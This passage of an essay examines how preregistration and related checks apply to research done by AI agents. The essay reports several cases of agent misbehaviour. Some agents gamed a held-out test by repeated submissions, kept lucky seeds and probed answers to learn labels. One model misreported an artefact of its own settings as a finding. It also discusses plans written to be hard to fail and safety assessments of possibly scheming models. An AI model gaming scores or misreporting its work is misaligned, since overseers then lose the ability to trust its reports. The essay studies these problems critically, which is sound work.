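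In most sciences, later work exposes such misjudgements. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because a company that wrongly judged a system safe might deploy it before anyone found the error.

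Developers will also have to combine many studies into an overall safety assessment, which Bowkis and colleagues define as an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. In their example, ten papers each provide evidence that a model is not scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how AI models behave, so anyone who treats them as independent will be far too confident.

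Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Start with even odds that the model is scheming. Suppose an honest model is three times as likely as a scheming one to produce the favourable result in each paper. If the papers are independent, ten favourable results make honesty 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as likely as scheming, so the risk appears to be about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming model would pass the tests as easily as an honest one. The evidence is then only about ten times as likely under honesty as under scheming:

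risk ≈ 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 9%.

All ten papers could be correct about what they measured, but another hundred papers based on the same theory would still leave the risk at about 9%, because none of them would test the theory.

Research by AI agents may make the problem worse. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce more papers than anyone can check for common assumptions. Asking an agent to pick out the few most important papers doesn't solve this, since people then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from safety engineers, who have proposed mapping the links between pieces of evidence with Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain claims depend on one another.

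A fixed plan helps with some of this. The researcher can state beforehand what the caving rate is a proxy for, and what result would persuade her that it is a bad one. A laboratory can do the same for a safety assessment by listing which studies will count, what each one assumes and how it will combine the results. Nobody could then leave out an unfavourable study or give it less weight after seeing its results. Readers could also see from the listed assumptions that all ten papers depend on one theory.

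But the plan can't supply the 10% in the calculation, which is the chance that the theory is wrong. Someone has to estimate that, and may put it at 1% or fail to notice that the papers depend on the theory at all. Plans could even make the evidence more alike. If a laboratory reuses one good template for every study, any weakness in it, such as including only users who are wrong, will affect every study, and each will still pass its check.

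### Plans that are too easy to satisfy

Rewarding AI agents or people for keeping to their plans gives them a reason to write plans that are hard to fail. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the link between full analysis plans and cleaner results might not last if journals required such plans, because authors who now choose to write them may take more care than authors who have to.

A plan can be easy to satisfy because its decision rule is lax. Suppose an agent proposes to count the method as a success if the treatment arm's average is lower than the control arm's. A useless method would pass half the time. If the agent adds two more measures and accepts success on any of the three, a useless method passes with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, provided the measures are independent. Under the caving plan's rule, with a spread of 3 points between runs, a useless method would need a chance drop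 of about 7.5 points, or six standard errors, which practically never happens. The researcher should try any proposed rule on artificial data and reject the plan if a useless method would often pass.

Simulation won't detect a plan whose question is trivial. An agent could propose to test the models on the same questions used in the practice dialogues. The plan would still pass a method that works and fail a useless one, but the researcher would learn almost nothing from the result. The agent could also narrow the claim until it was bound to be true, for instance by limiting it to geography questions after a pilot had shown that the method worked well on those.

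Waks and Glocker have proposed, but not run, an evaluation to test whether agents trained or selected on approved claims would behave like this. Evaluators would fix a demanding task and the claim that the agent has to establish, so that the agent couldn't swap them for easier ones. They would give each agent the same resources, record every attempt, including failures, and note when an agent narrowed or abandoned a study. They would also measure the scientific value of the work separately from whether it passed the check.

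The measure of scientific value is the weak point, because it requires people to make the judgement that the check was meant to spare them. In registered reports, reviewers make that judgement at the start, so the results can't sway their view of whether the question is worth asking. According to Chambers and Tzavella, *PLOS Biology* and *Nature Human Behaviour* assess the importance of the question, while *Cortex* and *Royal Society Open Science* ask only whether it is scientifically valid. The stricter standard would suit agents better, because an agent can produce valid but pointless studies with very little effort. A reviewer could ask what the researcher would do differently if the result were negative, and reject the plan if the answer is "nothing".

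## Research that cannot be planned in advance

The caving plan was possible because the researcher already had a method, a guess about its effect and a way to measure it. Many projects start without all three. One group, which included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to know how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. A persona here is a character that a model takes on, such as a cheerful helper or a villain.

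A researcher writing a plan for this question would get stuck in the first few fields. She doesn't yet know which traits make up a persona, so she can't state a hypothesis about them. She might measure how wordy a persona is by counting words from a fixed list, and find that the count mostly reflects the topic of conversation. Controlling the persona could mean retraining the model's weights or adjusting its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. She won't know which comparison is worth making until she has tried both.

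*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes an AI agent's attempt at the same question. The agent planned to show that the traits it trained would carry over to untrained behaviour. An early test showed no sign of this, and the agent dropped the claim within ten hours. It then built its paper around another claim, but a later comparison with a rival steering method overturned it. A plan registered in the first hour would have covered very little of the later work.

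### Arguments over planning exploration

Critics of preregistration argue that a fixed test can be no more informative than the theory behind it. Suppose a researcher registers the prediction that training on a cheerful tone will change at least three of five listed traits. Even if she follows the plan exactly, the result won't mean much if the five traits aren't real parts of a persona, and the plan may make a poor test look rigorous.

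Another argument is that the plan is unnecessary, because the data are the same whether someone thought of a hypothesis before or after seeing them. On this view, a pattern found by searching is weak evidence because of the search, and the researcher can correct for this without a plan by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. A pattern that passes this stricter threshold deserves as much confidence as a planned result that passed at 5%.

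This works only if she knows how large the search was. The log lists the comparisons the agent made, but not those it would have made if the data had looked different. Gunsilius and colleagues estimate the effect of such hidden choices by rerunning the agent hundreds of times on parts of the data.

Unplanned tests can also be better than planned ones, because a researcher who notices that her word list measures topic instead of what she intended can replace it immediately. With a fixed plan, she would have to either report a measure she no longer trusts or amend the plan, and in a project like this one she might have to amend it every day.

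Defenders of preregistration reply that researchers can still explore freely under a plan, as long as they label the work as exploratory. A researcher could register a single paragraph saying that an agent will spend two weeks looking for patterns in a set of files, and that nothing it finds there will count as confirmed. Readers would then know to treat the results as tentative.

Labelling work as exploratory is less useful for an agent than for a person, because an agent's log already shows that it was searching. But few readers will go through thousands of log entries, so a paragraph saying so still helps. The label can also do harm if people treat exploratory work as second-rate. A laboratory that rewards its agents only for confirmed claims will get very little exploration. Neither side claims that a plan improves the exploration itself, so it matters how well agents explore without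 one.

### Agents left to choose their own methods

Agents have done very well without a plan when they had a score to improve. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe nine Anthropic agents that used a weaker model's labels to train a strong model to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model could reach with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, the agents' method would reach 79.4% accuracy and the researchers' would reach 64.6%.

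The comparison is uneven because the agents worked for 800 hours in total and could invent new methods. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the supposedly held-out test guided their search. Some tried many seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Others changed their answer to a single question and watched the score to learn which answer was correct. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

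While developing the system, Wen and colleagues also tried giving the agents more structure. In one fixed workflow, the agents had to propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a quick test, train in full and analyse the results. Agents with this workflow did worse than agents with none. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, they moved to full training too soon, whereas agents without the workflow first tested the assumption with a small experiment. Giving the agents a long list of specific ideas, which Claude wrote in advance, led to much worse results. Most of the list came from a few approaches, and many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. These findings come from development runs, which Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale.

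A full comparison tested a looser kind of guidance, in which nine agents each received a different broad direction. They improved faster and reached a higher final score than nine agents given no direction. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

Chen and colleagues tested more specific guidance in their work on ten kinds of misbehaviour. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each of 30 runs started from one of these ideas, and in 30 others the AI chose its own direction. The two groups scored similarly. Giving five parallel agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

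This doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because agents in both groups had read the same survey of published research, which is full of human ideas. Agents with an assigned idea had to try it faithfully first but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better, so they were not following a fixed plan.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' best methods with the human ideas as written, and the agents' methods did better on all seven kinds of misbehaviour for which there were human ideas. But the researchers who proposed those ideas had at most eight hours and could not revise them after a test. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it probably owes something to luck. If 150 methods were equally good and the scores had a random error of 2 points, the best would appear about 5 points better than it was.

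In both studies, people had already fixed the tests and the scoring. The agents chose the method and, in Chen and colleagues' study, the training data. The results are therefore evidence against specifying methods too early. They don't show that agents could do without the other parts of a plan.

### Agents facing an open question

The personas agent had no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave this agent and one other the central question of an unpublished paper each, with six days and $3,000 of model use per agent. The other agent's question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that differ from its usual data. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The original papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

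The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other paper scored 1, both clear rejections. The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but the agents responded poorly when those hypotheses failed. The agent working on tables dismissed six approaches within fourteen hours, using small tests. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a new approach, and instead wrote a paper arguing that no suitable signal existed. The personas agent had set aside about 42 hours for exploration but stopped after five.

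A small test is a poor reason to abandon an idea. Suppose an approach has a one in three chance of working, and a quick test would detect a working approach only 30% of the time. A useless approach passes 5% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the approach works is

(1/3 × 0.70) / (1/3 × 0.70 + 2/3 × 0.95) ≈ 27%.

The failed test has barely changed the odds, so the agent should run a larger one.

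The agents could consult an AI reviewer, which never recommended accepting a draft and raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started over with copies of themselves that had no memory of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. Their instructions called for 48 hours of exploration before writing, unless another agent judged that they had explored enough, but they still settled on an approach early.

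There were only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. When the tables project was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent registered its hypotheses and honestly reported a negative result, but the work had much the same problems because registration did not help the agent think of a better experiment.

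Newer models have similar difficulties. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

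In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The standard is demanding, and work that falls short can still be useful to someone who checks and corrects it.

### What a score changes

When a task has a score, an agent can tell within an hour whether a new approach beats the old one, so it loses little by trying something strange. On an open question, the agent first has to decide what would count as progress. If it decides badly, it may reject a good idea or keep refining a bad one, and it will have no score to help it detect the mistake.

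Agents also get stuck on scored problems, but there the score can be used to get them unstuck. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often levelled off at very different scores, and that much more computing didn't close the gap. The paper's method periodically stops the agent and starts several copies with the same files but an empty conversation history. After a fixed time, the work continues from the copy with the highest score. Across 13 tasks, this raised the average score by 66% compared with a single run, and by 44% compared with the best of several separate runs that used the same total computing.

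This method needs a numerical measure to identify the best copy. The personas agent had only its AI reviewer to judge by. Both papers deserved rejection, so nobody knows whether that reviewer would have recognised a good paper.

A score isn't enough for agents to succeed on every problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This problem may have required a new idea, while small adjustments may have been enough for Wen and colleagues' problem, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

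When a problem is scored, people can leave the method open and focus on specifying the test data, the measure and the number of attempts in advance. For an open question, they have to let the agent explore first and can start specifying details once it has found something.

### Exploring first and testing on untouched data

The simplest compromise is to separate the search from the test. Suppose the caving experiment succeeds, and the researcher wants to know what the practice dialogues changed inside the model. She could proceed like this:

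1. Before the agent looks at anything, she writes 600 new questions and puts 300 of them out of its reach. She also withholds half of the trained models, seeds 7 to 12 in each arm.
2. The agent explores the rest as it likes, and the system logs every comparison. It might examine 1,000 patterns of activation. About 50 would differ between the arms at the 5% level even if the training had changed none of them.
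3. She picks the most promising pattern and writes an ordinary plan for it, with one prediction, one measure and a decision rule.
4. She freezes the plan, releases the withheld questions and models, and has the agent run the test once.

What to withhold depends on the claim. If the researcher had withheld only the questions, a pattern found only in the twelve models the agent explored could have passed the test.

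Similarly, Wen and colleagues took two methods that their agents had found on the chat task and tried them on mathematics and coding problems, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. One method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are much worse for code. They also tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

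Researchers can easily use up untouched data by making decisions with it. Chen and colleagues used their held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further, so it no longer provided an independent test of those methods. They relied instead on Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, because they had not used it to select anything. On Petri, the chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison.

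A checker can treat the final test on the withheld data like any other planned experiment, and access records can show that nobody opened the files early. This check doesn't cover the quality of the earlier search. If the agent dismissed the most important pattern after one small test, the final result can be sound even though the search missed that pattern. Withholding data also makes the estimates less precise. With six models per arm instead of twelve, the 95% interval for a difference in caving rates widens from about ±2.5 points to ±3.9. If the prediction fails, the researcher can't revise it and test the new version on the same data.

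### Registering each small step

When a project changes direction every few hours, researchers can instead record a small prediction before each test. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a system for this called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The AI agent enters each new hypothesis in a registry, along with an observation that would test it and a probability that it is true. After a test, the agent adds the result and a new probability, with its reasons. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only if the probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is at most 0.2. The agent can also shelve a hypothesis, but it must explain why. New hypotheses can refine or merge old ones only if the old ones already have some evidence.

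The agent can add entries to the log but not change or delete them, and each entry contains a hash of the one before. A reader can therefore follow an idea, even an unsuccessful one, from proposal to verdict. This would be useful with many agents, since Takahara and Mizoguchi cite an analysis in which agents ignored evidence in about two-thirds of their records and revised their beliefs after a refutation only about a quarter of the time.

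In tests of the protocol, an agent running GPT-5.5 worked on three questions about crystals. For each, it had to work out which crystal structures a model of atomic forces predicts for a family of compounds, and why. In one project, a textbook explanation started at 0.50 and fell to 0.14. The agent proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. These failures led it to an exception that became part of its final rule. All three final rules correctly predicted the structures of some compounds that the agent had not examined when it formed the rules.

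The recorded probabilities let a reader check the agent's reasoning with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence.

The agent's probability for one hypothesis rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests. The odds went from 0.82 to 4.9, so the agent treated the two results together as six times as likely if the hypothesis was true as if it was false. Someone who knows the subject can judge whether the tests were that convincing.

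The registry can't make this judgement. The agent chooses the probabilities and certifies that its evidence is trustworthy. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. The agent may have given high probabilities only to good ideas, or it may not have tested its favourites hard enough. Merged hypotheses started at 0.81 on average, which is above the threshold for support, so many of them didn't need to gain probability to reach it. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest having a program or a separate agent check the evidence.

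A checker also needs the log of commands, because an agent could run a calculation first and register the "prediction" afterwards. Even if the agent records everything honestly, the researcher loses the known error rate of a single planned test. A final probability of 0.97 is the agent's opinion after trying perhaps sixteen hypotheses, and nobody has measured how often such opinions are right. Takahara and Mizoguchi compared the protocol with an ordinary planning agent, which never recorded a change of belief, but they did not test whether either reached more accurate conclusions.

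In the personas project, such a registry would have shown within hours that the agent was abandoning ideas after small tests. Someone checking it on the first evening could have told the agent to run larger tests.

### Waiting for the next model

It is hard to guarantee that data have been withheld from a researcher when anyone can query a public language model at any time. A researcher who uses a model to label documents can try fifty prompts in an afternoon, register the best one and claim that it was her first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes testing on a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher develops her procedure on current models and registers it, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. She then runs the study on the first eligible release.

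The rule for choosing models has to be precise enough for a stranger to apply. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting limits such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. The plan should also specify how many unusable answers would disqualify a model, and what to do if a new family appears.

Thomas and colleagues tried the idea on two tasks in which the right answer was "no effect". In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, although people had presumably written them all. In the other, models compared a person's food diaries from two days and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day had no real tendency to be lower. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and looked for combinations that produced a false effect.

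| Task | False effects on one model | Vanished on the next model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% |

They also followed their own advice and registered the experiment before the next eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of seven combinations that gave a false effect on the previous model did not give one on Grok 4.20.

Part of this protection is against luck. In the diary task, a false effect meant that the model chose the later day for at least 53 of 100 people. A hundred coin tosses would give at least 53 heads about 31% of the time, so a lucky result would fail to recur about 69% of the time, close to the 72.7% that Thomas and colleagues measured. A new model may therefore offer little more protection here than a fresh set of diaries would. Its advantage is that readers can be sure the researcher hadn't already tried it.

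A researcher who waits for a new model still needs a registered procedure. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false effect with at least one combination, so a researcher who searched again on the new model would probably have found one. Thomas and colleagues also selected diaries in which the later day really was lower, and found that the protocol didn't noticeably reduce the chance of detecting real effects.

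An ordinary time stamp doesn't prove that the experiment was run after it was registered. Here the model's release date does, unless the researcher had early access, as employees of the company that built the model often do. The typical wait was about ten days, which is short for a person but long for an agent that can finish the analysis in an hour.

The approach suits research that uses a language model as a measuring instrument, but it is harder to apply when the model is the object of study. If the personas researchers found a trait in one model but not in the next, the original finding might have been a fluke, or the new model might have different personas. A pattern of activations in one model has no exact counterpart in another, and if the next release is available only as a paid service, the researcher can't examine its activations. She could still register a prediction about its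 behaviour, such as which kinds of false belief it will give in to most often.
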